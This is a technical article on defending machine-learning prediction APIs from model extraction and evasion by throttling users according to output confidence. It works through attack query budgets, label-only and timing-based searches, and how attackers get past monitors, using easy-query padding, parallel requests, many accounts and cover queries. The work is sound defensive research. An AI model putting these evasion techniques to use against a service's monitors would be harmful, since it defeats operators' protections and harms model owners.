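# Throttling machine-learning prediction services by output confidence

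## Why repeated queries matter and what confidence reveals

Throttling by output confidence is a way to protect a machine-learning model that outsiders can query but cannot inspect. The operator records how strongly the model favoured each of its recent answers to a user. If the record looks more like an attack than ordinary use, the operator limits, slows, charges for or degrades later answers. The approach combines two older subjects, measuring uncertainty in a model's outputs and controlling access to a service, each of which has a much larger literature than the combination.

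A prediction service runs a model of this kind on the inputs it receives and returns the outputs, usually through a programming interface (API). The operator may want to keep the model secret because it was expensive to build, or because it detects spam or fraud and spammers who knew how it worked could evade it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a tension between this secrecy and public access, since every answer that helps a customer also reveals something about the model. Each answer reveals only a little, so anyone who wants to copy the model or find its mistakes has to collect many.

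### What a service returns

*MISLEADER* (2025), a paper on defences against copying, distinguishes soft labels, which list a probability for every class, from hard labels, which name only the winning class. Suppose a service sorts email into spam, promotional and personal messages. For each message, the model computes a raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the three scores and divides each result by the total of the exponentiated scores to get probabilities. If these are 0.70 for spam, 0.20 for promotional and 0.10 for personal, a hard-label service returns "spam", while a soft-label service returns all three numbers.

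Confidence is how strongly the model's output favours one class, and it can be measured in several ways from the three probabilities, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The simplest measure is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top class, here 0.70. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes. Here it is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.16 bits. It ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, when the three classes tie, so high entropy means low confidence. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes, here 0.50.

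The three measures can disagree, as two further messages show:

| Probabilities (spam, promotional, personal) | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.02 |
| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.22 |

The message in the middle row lies almost on the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. A slight rewording could change its label from "spam" to "promotional". The message in the bottom row has the same top probability and a higher entropy, but its top two probabilities are further apart. An operator looking for people who probe the boundary would therefore learn more from the margin than from the top probability or the entropy.

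### Copying the model

In model extraction, an attacker trains a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The simplest case is logistic regression, a two-class model that computes the probability of one class as σ(w·x + β). The input x has d features, w is a list of d weights, β is a constant and σ is the S-shaped function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). An attacker who receives the probability can invert σ to find the value of w·x + β, which gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the weights and β. With d + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for all of them.

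Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy such models, and 113 at most. The theft would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand predictions. They then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. Two models on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and the slowest attack lasted about 35 minutes.

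Hiding the probabilities did not prevent extraction, but it increased the number of queries needed. Labels alone give the attacker no equation to solve, so the attacker varies an input until the label changes, collects points close to the decision boundary and fits a copy to them. For two-class models this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. For logistic models with more than two classes, the average rose from 260 to 26,000. A less exact copy of a two-class model took 827 queries and matched the original on over 99% of tested inputs. Rounding the probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened the equation-solving attack on the multiclass models, but it still did far better than attacks with labels alone.

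These targets were tiny by present standards; the neural networks among them had 20 hidden units. Attacks on larger models usually aim to copy behaviour without recovering parameters. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is a standard and legitimate technique, but it is a form of extraction when the owner of the copied model has not authorised it. The software-security foundation OWASP publishes AI security guidance called the AI Exchange. Its page *Input threats* treats "model distillation" as another name for this kind of theft. The page also reports Anthropic's February 2026 warning that competitors could use such copying to strip a model of its safeguards.

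Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, compared the query budgets of six families of extraction attack. Their figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are historical now, but they show how wide the range is:

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Queries | What the service returns |
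|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | Images from the model's own domain | Under 10,000 | Labels |
| Active learning | Images from the model's own domain | 1,000–9,000 | Labels |
| Knockoff | Natural images from elsewhere | 1,000–50,000 | Logits |
| Copycat CNN | Natural images from elsewhere | 1,000–50,000 | Labels |
| Jacobian | A limited set of images from the domain | 10,000–150,000 | Labels |
| DataFree | Synthetic images | 20 million | Logits |

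The classification task is the same in every row, and most of the difference comes from what the attacker already has. An attacker with a good collection of relevant images needs only labels for them, while one with no images has to generate inputs and learn from the model which ones are informative.

### Searching for an input that fools it

The other main abuse is evasion, in which an attacker tries to get the model to mislabel a particular input, such as a spam message or an altered photograph. The attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the input, guided by the model's answers, until the model mislabels it. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can submit two nearly identical inputs, see which one lowers the probability of the correct class, and keep changing the input in that direction.

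An attacker who sees only labels has to work from the decision boundary. According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), one of the earliest methods walked randomly along the boundary to find a point closer to the original image, which took many queries. A later method, HopSkipJumpAttack, estimates the slope at a boundary point, then runs a binary search back towards the original image to land on the boundary again.

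Such searches now take fairly few queries. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six label-only attacks on the harder task of forcing one chosen wrong class, allowing 500 to 5,000 queries per image. SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, which covers an earlier guide from the US standards institute NIST, reported that successful evasion takes fewer than 1,000 queries and concluded that limits on query volume would not deter it. That conclusion holds for limits high enough for a busy customer, but not for a limit of 50 queries a day, which few customers would accept.

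The two abuses are also linked. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) gives two motives for extraction: theft and reconnaissance, in which the attacker copies the model to prepare further attacks where no operator is watching. Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries copying saves in an attack on a face-recognition model. An earlier attack that reconstructed faces from the training data needed about 20,600 queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40 people in the set. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, and the rest of the work ran offline. A throttle that acts only after the copy is complete therefore misses the evasion attempts too, since, according to OWASP, finding evasive inputs on a similar model takes no queries to the original.

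### Why confidence may separate abuse from ordinary use

Label-only evasion searches repeatedly query near the decision boundary, and so do some extraction methods. One strategy that Tramèr and colleagues tried is to train a rough copy of the model and send the service the inputs about which the copy is least certain. Ordinary inputs seem to fall elsewhere, since test points in the same experiments on multiclass logistic models appeared to lie far from the boundary on average. A long run of near-ties between classes from one account would therefore be unusual. For neural networks, querying near the boundary gave the attackers little advantage over random queries, at least within the query budgets tested, so attackers would have little reason to do it.

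Other extraction attacks, including Knockoff, Copycat and DataFree, leave a different trace because they send out-of-distribution inputs, which do not resemble the data the model was built for. Detecting such inputs is an established research problem. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) presents it as a way for a system to flag inputs it may get wrong instead of answering them incorrectly. Throttling adapts the same detection score for use against abusive customers.

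The standard score is the maximum softmax probability, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They measured how often a random in-distribution input scored higher than a random out-of-distribution one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of scenes, and 91% for a classifier with 100 classes. A score closely related to entropy gave very similar results. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a baseline that was not trivial to beat.

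### Where the signal fails

Those percentages describe a ranking, which can be good even when the individual confidence values are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 80% confidence on the images it got wrong. A rule that flagged only answers below, say, 60% confidence would have passed many of these. The ranking also gets worse when the foreign inputs are similar to the familiar ones. With a grammatical tagger built for newspaper text, the score distinguished newspaper text from blog posts only 61% of the time.

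An attacker can choose what to send, and those inputs need not look out-of-distribution. The MixMatch attack uses some of the fewest queries in the table above, and its inputs come from the model's own domain. The signal from out-of-distribution inputs is therefore weakest against the attackers who need the fewest queries.

A confidence threshold that suits an older model may not suit a newer one. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary inputs, whereas the usual complaint about neural networks has been overconfidence. One of the three, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An older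 and less accurate model had a gap of 3.8 points. A threshold chosen for the older model could therefore flag honest customers of ConvNeXt. Rescaling the outputs cut ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points on ordinary images. On heavily corrupted images, however, rescaling made another recent model's calibration worse, which matters because operators watching for extraction want to recognise unusual inputs.

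Even with perfect calibration, low confidence would not be a reliable sign of bad intent, since honest users also send hard cases. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) gives the example of a medical scan that a model scores 0.51 for malignant and 0.49 for benign. A clinic that submitted only the scans its own doctors found difficult would get many such near-ties. Some inputs are ambiguous for people as well. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points to research in which annotators' disagreement about the right label carries information about how ambiguous the task is. Low confidence is the correct output for such inputs, regardless of the sender's motives.

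High confidence can be suspicious as well as low confidence. OWASP notes that confidence typically trends upward across the inputs in an evasion search, and that unusually high confidence can be a weak sign of membership inference, in which someone tests whether a known person's data was in the training set. The order and spread of a user's scores may therefore hold information that is lost in their average.

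### Possible responses and current guidance

Once an account looks suspicious, the operator can cap its queries in a given period, delay its answers or charge more per query. The operator can also make the user spend computing time on a puzzle before receiving each answer, as Dziedzic and colleagues proposed. Another option is to degrade the answers by rounding or removing probabilities, adding noise or returning wrong labels. The last resort is to suspend or ban the account. A mistaken delay is a nuisance to most honest users, but a deliberately wrong answer may do harm before anyone notices. Delay is unsuitable for some services, and OWASP names emergency dispatch, medical triage and real-time fraud detection as possible exceptions to rate limiting.

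OWASP calculates that an attack of 10,000 queries at one per minute takes about 167 hours, or seven days. At the same rate, the 41-query extraction of 2016 would take 41 minutes, an evasion search of 500 to 5,000 queries would take between eight hours and three and a half days, and the 20-million-query attack would take 38 years. These figures assume a single account. An attacker with 100 accounts would finish the seven-day attack in under two hours, so OWASP recommends an overall cap in addition to the limit for each user, along with checks that make new accounts harder to open.

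As of August 2026, the guidance treats the parts of a confidence-based throttle as separate controls. Rate limiting restricts how often a user may query. Obscuring confidence means rounding or withholding the probabilities, but the operator can still use them internally because a service that returns only labels still computes the full output. The control for unwanted series of inputs looks for patterns across many queries, such as dense groups of near-identical inputs or a systematic sweep of the whole input space. The guidance mentions thresholds on output confidence under another control, for anomalous single inputs. OWASP advises operators to test such detection on normal use and set the threshold so that it wrongly flags an acceptable share of legitimate requests (the false-positive rate). The rate-limiting control includes "dynamic throttling based on risk" but leaves the operator to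 decide how to measure risk.

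## A confidence-based query limit worked through with numbers

### A fixed quota and how attackers stretch it

A fixed quota gives every account the same number of queries in a period, regardless of how confident the model is in its answers. Operators often implement one as a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that can hold b units, and the service adds units at a steady rate r until the bucket is full. If the bucket holds at least one unit when a query arrives, the service deducts one and answers; otherwise it rejects the query or delays it. Over any period of length t, an account can use at most b + rt units.

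If a bucket holds 1,000 units and refills at 1,000 a day, a user who starts with a full one can send 1,000 queries at once and then one every 86 seconds. A quota that resets at midnight is looser, because a user can send 1,000 queries just before midnight and 1,000 more just after.

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes a token bucket of this kind. In November 2026 the lowest standard tier allowed 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model. At those rates 10,000 short queries would take between two and a half and ten minutes, so a quota meant to hinder extraction has to be much lower. Separate limits on the volume of text and on monthly spending ($500 in that tier) also apply.

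Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, tested an attack under a quota that low on DatumBox, a text-analysis service whose free licence allowed 1,000 calls a day. They sent it tweets, recorded whether it labelled each one subjective or objective, and trained a small neural network to reproduce its labels. For each of the two labels, they then measured the share of tweets given that label by DatumBox that the copy labelled differently. The figures below are the larger of the two shares.

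Ten days of quota yielded 10,000 labels. When the attackers used half of them for training and half for testing, the mismatch was 12.88%. With only 100 training tweets, it was 33.78%. The attackers then tried active learning. They ran new tweets through the copy, which used no quota, and sent DatumBox only those that the copy scored close to its threshold between the two labels. For comparison, they also trained copies on the same number of randomly chosen tweets.

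| Training tweets | Mismatch with active learning | Mismatch with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (starting point) | 33.78% | 33.78% |
| 324 | 28.38% | 31.08% |
| 679 | 24.32% | 30.77% |
| 1,107 | 19.23% | 31.08% |
| 5,000 | not tested | 12.88% |

Active learning closed about 70% of the gap between the poorest copy and the best one, using two days of quota instead of ten. The size of the effect is uncertain because all but the last row use the same 100 test tweets. The percentages fit a split of 74 tweets with one label and 26 with the other, so one tweet in the smaller group changes that group's rate by almost four points. If that is the split, the final actively trained copy got 19 of the 100 tweets wrong and the randomly trained one got 31 wrong. The difference is probably real, but the right-hand column stays flat and then drops sharply at 5,000, which suggests a good deal of noise.

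In a second experiment on the same service, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, made up for missing labels with synthetic data. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produced artificial tweets, as word counts with labels, and a second learned to tell them from real ones. A copy trained on 100 real tweets disagreed with DatumBox on 45.0% of test tweets, little better than guessing between two labels. Adding 100 synthetic examples cut this to 27.4%, close to the 25.8% for a copy trained on 3,000 real tweets. With 300 synthetic examples, the mismatch rose again to 31.8%, which the paper attributes to errors in some of the generated labels.

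An attacker would need labelled test data to find out that 100 synthetic examples worked better than 300. The test set had 500 tweets, so the whole experiment used 600 calls to the service rather than 100, which is still less than one day's quota.

A limit based on confidence would affect these two methods differently. Active learning selects queries that the copy classifies with low confidence, and as the copy improves, the original should increasingly classify them with low confidence too. Shi and colleagues worked from labels alone, so they could not check this. Synthetic data stays on the attacker's computer, so a limit on queries cannot affect it.

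### Charging more for uncertain answers

A confidence-based limit keeps the daily allowance but varies how much of it each query uses. In this example, with invented numbers, each account has 1,000 units a day and a query uses 1 + 9h units, where h is the entropy of the answer divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of classes. The value of h ranges from 0 for a fully confident answer, which uses one unit, to 1 for a tie between all the classes, which uses ten. For the three-class email sorter, h = 0.05 means that the top class has a probability a little above 99%. The message scored 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 has h = 0.73 and uses 7.6 units.

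This example has three customers. The ordinary user gets confident answers (h = 0.05) to 95% of queries and uncertain ones (h = 0.6) to the other 5%, so each query uses an average of 0.95 × 1.45 + 0.05 × 6.4, or about 1.70 units. The honest specialist, such as a clinic that submits only difficult scans, averages h = 0.5. The prober searches near the decision boundary and averages h = 0.7.

| Customer | Cost per query | Queries per day | Days for 10,000 queries | Days with ten accounts |
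|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone under a flat quota | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Ordinary user | 1.70 | 589 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Honest specialist | 5.5 | 182 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Prober | 7.3 | 137 | 73 | 7.3 |

A flat quota that limited the prober to 137 queries a day would impose the same limit on everyone. The confidence-based limit allows the ordinary user 4.3 times as many, which is its main advantage over a flat quota. It does not help against an attacker whose inputs look ordinary. Someone who copies a model with images from its own domain, as in the MixMatch attack, would get roughly the ordinary user's allowance and could finish 10,000 queries in 17 days.

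The honest specialist, a clinic with 300 scans a day, would need 1,650 units and would run out well before the end of the day. Changing the multiplier from 9 would not help much. The prober's entropy is only 1.4 times the specialist's, so no multiplier can make the prober use up more than 1.4 times as many units per query. A steeper curve could separate them further, and the puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed do get exponentially harder. But a steeper curve helps only if honest specialists reliably have lower entropy than probers, and some of them will not.

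Spreading the queries over ten accounts cuts the prober's time from 73 days to 7.3. Eight accounts are enough to bring it below the ten days a single account would need under the flat quota. If the operator gives each new account a full token bucket, a prober with 73 new accounts has 73,000 units, enough to make all 10,000 queries on the first day without waiting for refills. New accounts should therefore start with a small allowance. Anthropic may place new customers in a tier below its standard limits until they have built up a history of use, and cites preventing fraud and abuse as a reason.

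Entropy is also a poor measure of closeness to the decision boundary when a model has many classes. An exact tie between two classes, with nothing on the others, has an entropy of one bit. For a ten-class model the maximum is 3.32 bits, so h is only 0.30 and the query uses 3.7 units. With 1,000 classes, h is 0.10 and the query uses 1.9 units. An evasion search moving along the boundary between two of those 1,000 classes could make 525 queries a day, nearly as many as the ordinary user in the table. To limit such searches, an operator could set the units per query by the margin instead, for example 1 + 9(1 − margin), so that every exact two-way tie uses ten units.

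Another practical difficulty is that the service has to run the model before it can calculate how many units to deduct. It could set aside the maximum of ten units when a query arrives and return the unused units afterwards. Anthropic handles a similar problem this way when it counts input text, estimating the amount at the start of a request and correcting it as the request proceeds.

### Padding with easy queries

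An operator might prefer to leave most customers alone and act only when an account's average entropy exceeds a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 0.3 and every account may send 1,000 queries a day. The prober can stay under the ceiling by mixing hard queries at h = 0.7 with easy ones at h = 0.05. If x is the share of hard queries, the average is 0.7x + 0.05(1 − x), which reaches 0.3 when x is about 0.38. The prober can therefore send 384 hard queries a day without exceeding the ceiling, almost three times the 137 possible under the charge.

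Padding works against the averaging rule because each easy query lowers the average. Under additive charges, an easy query only adds to the total. The same mixture would use an average of 3.7 units per query and use up the allowance after 270 queries, of which only 104 would be hard. A prober who padded would need 96 days to get 10,000 hard answers, instead of 73 without padding. The honest specialist, whose average is 0.5, triggers the averaging rule by working normally, while an attacker who knows about the rule can avoid it by padding.

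One advantage of averages is that they do not depend on volume. A large company that sends 50,000 ordinary queries a day has the same average as a small one, but under additive charges it would use about 85,000 units a day. The operator would have to sell it a bigger allowance, which an attacker could also buy. The operator could instead limit only the number of hard answers, for example to 100 a day with h above 0.5. Easy queries would not reduce that count either, but an attacker who could estimate h would choose inputs that scored just below 0.5.

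### Delays and parallel requests

Delaying answers seems gentler than charging for them, because every customer eventually gets an answer, but a delay slows a user much less when the service accepts parallel requests, as most do. With a ten-second delay, 10,000 queries take nearly 28 hours if the user waits for each answer before sending the next. The number of answers per second is the number of requests in progress divided by the time each one takes, so a user with 100 parallel requests gets ten answers a second and finishes the 10,000 queries in under 17 minutes.

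Hosting companies publish limits that allow much more than this. DeepInfra, which runs models for other developers, allows each account 200 simultaneous requests per model, which it calculates as about 1,200 a minute if each takes ten seconds (*Rate Limits*). The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had no fixed limit in January 2025, though its service slowed down under heavy load. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek API Docs*, noted that a user could in theory send hundreds of requests in parallel and get through 10,000 items in almost no time. By November 2026, DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* listed caps of 2,500 simultaneous requests for one model and 500 for another, counted across all of an account's keys. At the higher cap, 10,000 short queries taking ten seconds each would finish in 40 seconds.

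Parallel requests help least when each query depends on the previous answer, as in a binary search towards the boundary. But many evasion searches send queries in batches. The attack by Biton and colleagues, described below, sends 20 variants of an image at each step, and the attacker can wait for all 20 answers at once. An attacker with many images to alter can also run a separate search on each in parallel.

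A delay therefore needs a cap on parallel requests. The payments company Stripe runs such a cap separately from its limit on the request rate. Stripe's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* says the cap was meant to stop users from overloading its most resource-intensive functions and solved that problem completely. For security, the cap has to be much tighter than those in the hosting companies' documents. A ten-second delay limits an account to one answer every ten seconds only if the account can have just one request open at a time, which would seriously inconvenience a customer who processes documents in bulk.

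### How a delay can reveal the confidence

Suppose the service returns only labels and delays each answer by 10h seconds. A confident answer at h = 0.05 arrives after half a second, and an uncertain one at h = 0.7 arrives after seven seconds. A client can divide the delay by ten to recover the entropy that the operator meant to hide. Under the charging scheme, an itemised bill also reveals the entropy, since a charge of 7.3 units occurs only when h = 0.7.

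The leak could do more harm than the throttle prevents. In a two-class model, the label and the entropy together determine the probability, which the equation-solving attack on logistic regression needs. Even if every query used the maximum of ten units, the 41 queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed on average would use 410 units, less than half the daily allowance. Small timing errors would make the copied model slightly inexact, but the attacker would still be far better off than with labels alone.

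Research on models whose running time depends on confidence shows that attackers can exploit much smaller timing differences. A multi-exit network has extra classifiers at several depths. If the top probability at one of them passes a threshold, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers, so confident answers arrive sooner. In *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) grouped inputs by response time and identified the exit each had taken with almost 100% accuracy. When they ran 16 models at once on four processors, average accuracy fell to between 71% and 99.7%, depending on the model and the data. They used the exits to improve guesses about whether an example was in the training data.

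Random noise hides such differences only until the attacker averages it out. From the test that Li and colleagues used, the number of times N that an attacker must repeat each of two queries to tell their delays apart with 95% confidence is

N = 2 × (1.96σ / Δ)²,

where Δ is the true difference in time and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If two exits are 5 milliseconds apart and network noise has a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the attacker needs 769 repetitions of each query. Under the invented delay of 10h seconds, answers at h = 0.50 and h = 0.51 are 100 milliseconds apart, and with the same noise two repetitions are enough. If the operator added random delays with a standard deviation of one second, the attacker would again need 769 repetitions to resolve a difference that small, but could still tell h = 0.05 from h = 0.7 with a single query to each.

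Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, identified exits with over 99% accuracy on ordinary graphics hardware, where the closest two were 0.26 milliseconds apart. Their attacker is the cloud provider, who measures time on the server and avoids network noise, so a remote customer would identify exits less accurately. But in the invented example, the confident and uncertain answers are 6.5 seconds apart, a gap 25,000 times as large.

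*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) used timing to guide an evasion search. Its target, the object detector YOLOv3, draws many overlapping boxes around possible objects, discards those with low confidence, and then merges the rest. When the detector is more confident about an object, more boxes survive and the merging takes longer. This relationship was only slightly weaker over a network connection than on the machine itself.

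At each step, the attackers made 20 slightly altered versions of an image, timed the detector on each, and moved the image towards the versions it processed fastest, because a short running time suggested that the detector was closer to missing the object. On 280 photographs, this search hid objects with clearly smaller changes than the same search using labels alone. The attackers compared their method only with a stripped-down version of itself, not with the best label-only attacks, so the result shows that timing is useful but not how much it would improve those attacks.

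Both groups considered defences. Biton and colleagues note that random delays have to be about as large as the variation they are meant to hide, and that making every answer take the same time makes them all as slow as the slowest, which for their detector could take minutes or even hours. Li and colleagues proposed TimeGuard, a method that adds less delay and computes it from the input and a secret key. The same input always gets the same delay, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. For data other than images, though, TimeGuard uses a hash that changes completely when the input changes even slightly, so an attacker could probably average over many nearly identical inputs instead.

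The problem is easier to solve for throttling than for these models, because an operator can choose what the delay depends on. The operator could set the delay once a day from the account's record over the previous day, so that no single answer has a visible effect. A running average updated after every query would be less safe. If the delay is ten seconds times the average entropy of the last 100 answers, replacing an answer at h = 0.05 with one at h = 0.7 lengthens it by 65 milliseconds, and an attacker can find that change by subtracting one delay from the next. For the same reason, a bill that gives only a daily total is safer than an itemised one.

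### Few attackers among many accounts

Because attackers are rare, a rule that flags accounts can also flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service has a million accounts, 100 of them hostile, and that the rule wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. The rule flags about 1,000 innocent accounts (0.1% of 999,900). Even if it also catches all 100 attackers, only 100 of the 1,100 flagged accounts, or 9%, are hostile. If it catches 80 of them, the share is 7%. The operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% to flag no more innocent accounts than hostile ones.

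The rate also needs a time period. If the operator repeats the test every day, and an innocent account has an independent 0.1% chance of failing each time, about 29,600 innocent accounts will have failed at least once after 30 days. In practice, the mistakes would fall mainly on customers with unusual or difficult inputs, so the same clinic might fail day after day while most accounts never did. Fewer customers would then be affected, but they would be much worse off.

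A second check can sharply reduce mistakes if it uses different evidence, such as payment details or links between accounts. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 innocent accounts, only about ten would remain flagged. Checking the same confidence scores again would remove far fewer mistakes, because the clinic's scans would look just as difficult the second time.

When ten of every eleven flagged accounts are innocent, automatic bans would mostly hit the wrong people, as abuse controls did in two incidents in June 2026. OWASP recommends choosing the response according to how certain the detection is and how much damage an attack could do, and accepts that logging alone may be enough when certainty is low or the impact negligible. At 9% certainty, a short delay or a request for more information about the account is easier to justify than a suspension. An additive charge flags nobody, so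 it avoids this decision, but the honest specialist still gets only 182 queries a day, compared with 589 for the ordinary user, and has no flag to appeal.

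## Two early monitors: queries near the boundary and information gained per user

Before anyone built a service that charged users for what their queries revealed, two groups of researchers each designed a monitor that checked a user's whole query history and raised an alarm if it looked like an attack. One monitor counted the queries close to the decision boundary, and the other estimated how good a copy of the model the user could already build. Neither measured the model's confidence in its answers.

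### The watermark-detector precedent

Boundary counting comes from digital watermarking, which hides a faint pattern in an image, film or recording for software to detect later. In a simple scheme, the detector multiplies each pixel by the matching value of the secret pattern, adds up the products and reports a watermark if the total exceeds a threshold. Playback equipment can use such a detector to enforce copyright. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2017) give the DVD copyright system as an example in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*.

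In what watermarking researchers call an oracle attack, an attacker with access to the detector keeps changing a marked image slightly until the detector no longer reports the mark, while trying to preserve the picture. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) pointed out in *Forgotten Siblings* that this is the same problem as an evasion search against a classifier that returns only labels. In both cases the attacker wants the smallest change that moves the input across a boundary.

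Watermarking researchers first tried to make the boundary harder to follow by randomising the answers near it or giving it a fractal shape, but attackers averaged out the randomness and traced the fractal's outline. The organisers of a public contest, Break Our Watermarking System, also set a quota. They allowed 30 detector calls a day in the first stage, then removed the limit in the second to test the scheme against a stronger attacker. *Fraternal Twins* (2017), an earlier version of Quiring, Arp and Rieck's paper, describes the contest.

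Barni, Comesana Alfaro and colleagues (2014), in *Are you threatening me?*, proposed instead leaving the detector unchanged and adding a second one, later called a metadetector, that looks for signs of an attack in the sequence of queries. The general version counts queries close to the boundary, since an attacker has to send many of them to locate it precisely. A more specialised version checks whether queries lie on a straight line. An attacker with one marked and one unmarked image can blend them in different proportions to find the point at which the mark disappears. All the blends lie on a line between the two, whereas unrelated images almost never line up.

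Tondi and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the metadetector and hides the attack among ordinary queries. In a simulation with signals of 400 values each, the line test could pick out three aligned queries among 297 dummies. Real photographs did not fit the simulation's statistical assumptions, and larger batches of queries made attacks harder to recognise. Boundary counting requires fewer assumptions about the attacker but needs more attack queries to be reliable. After an alarm, the operator could ban the user or switch to a more complicated detection rule.

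### Counting boundary queries in a decision tree

Quiring and colleagues used boundary counting to detect the theft of decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, such as whether a wine's alcohol content is above 10.5%, that lead to a leaf containing the answer. With numerical features, each leaf covers a box-shaped region of the input space. The commercial service BigML returned a confidence score that differed between leaves, and Tramèr and colleagues used it to tell which leaf an input had reached. Their attack then ran a binary search on every feature to find where each leaf's region ended.

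A binary search for the boundary makes most of its queries close to it. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, the first query is at 0.5 and each later one halves the remaining interval, so the kth query lies within 2⁻ᵏ of the boundary. In a search of ten queries, the last six are all within about 0.03 of the boundary.

The tree's confidence would not reveal this search, because a standard decision tree gives the same score to every input in a leaf, however close it is to the edge. The monitor therefore has to measure closeness to the edge in the input space. Quiring and colleagues did this by putting a margin just inside the edges of each leaf. They estimated how common each value of each feature was among the training examples that reached the leaf, and started the margin where values became rarer than a chosen cut-off. The margin is narrow where many training examples lie near an edge, so ordinary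 queries seldom fall in it.

For each leaf, the monitor calculates the share of queries that land in the margin. It raises an alarm if the average share across all leaves exceeds 0.3. The researchers set this threshold by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on data held back from training.

They tested the monitor on five public datasets, ranging from 150 iris flowers with four measurements each to 1,599 wines with 11 each. They used half of each dataset to build the tree and its margins, and the other half to simulate an honest user's queries. The figures below are averages over five repetitions. In the last two columns, the attacker sent 40 random "cover" queries for every real one.

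| Dataset | Leaves in the tree | Queries to copy it all, no monitor | Queries before the block | Leaves copied by then | Total queries with cover | Leaves copied with cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% | 4,412 | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% | 15,156 | 46% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8,974 | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 86,354 | 48% |
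| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 37,406 | 11% |

Without cover queries, the monitor blocked the attacker after 10% to 35% of the queries needed for the full tree. The researchers also tried returning random answers after the alarm. The attacker's binary search then found boundaries that did not exist and had made no further progress when they stopped it at one million queries. Random answers waste far more of an attacker's time than a block does, but an honest user flagged by mistake would receive them too.

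Padding with easy queries, which defeats a simple ceiling on average entropy, is harder here because the monitor averages over leaves. Repeating one easy query lowers the share in only one leaf, and an attacker who has not yet found the other leaves cannot target them. Since each real query came with 40 padding queries, dividing the totals by 41 gives the number of real queries. On the College data this is about 219, fewer than the 244 the attacker managed without padding. On Orange Juice it rises from 846 to about 2,100. Even there, under a quota of 1,000 queries a day, extracting half the tree with padding would take 86 days, compared with five days for the whole tree if there were no monitor.

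Realistic cover queries worked much better than random ones. An attacker who knew 10% of the training data and used it as cover, again at 40 to one, copied between 29% and 76% of the leaves. With 30% (about 240 examples for the wine data), the range was 85% to 100%, and with 50% the attacker copied every tree completely.

There is less evidence on false alarms. The honest user's average share never exceeded 0.2 at the end of a run, somewhat below the threshold of 0.3. But five datasets and five repetitions give only 25 honest histories. Even if these were independent, no false alarms in 25 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and a service with few attackers among its accounts needs a rate hundreds of times lower. There may also have been earlier alarms that can't be seen from the final share. When a leaf has received only three queries, one query in the margin puts its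 share at 0.33, so a monitor that checks continuously could flag a new customer by chance. The simulated users also drew their queries from the same data as the tree, unlike a clinic that submits only its difficult scans.

### Training a copy to see what a user has learned

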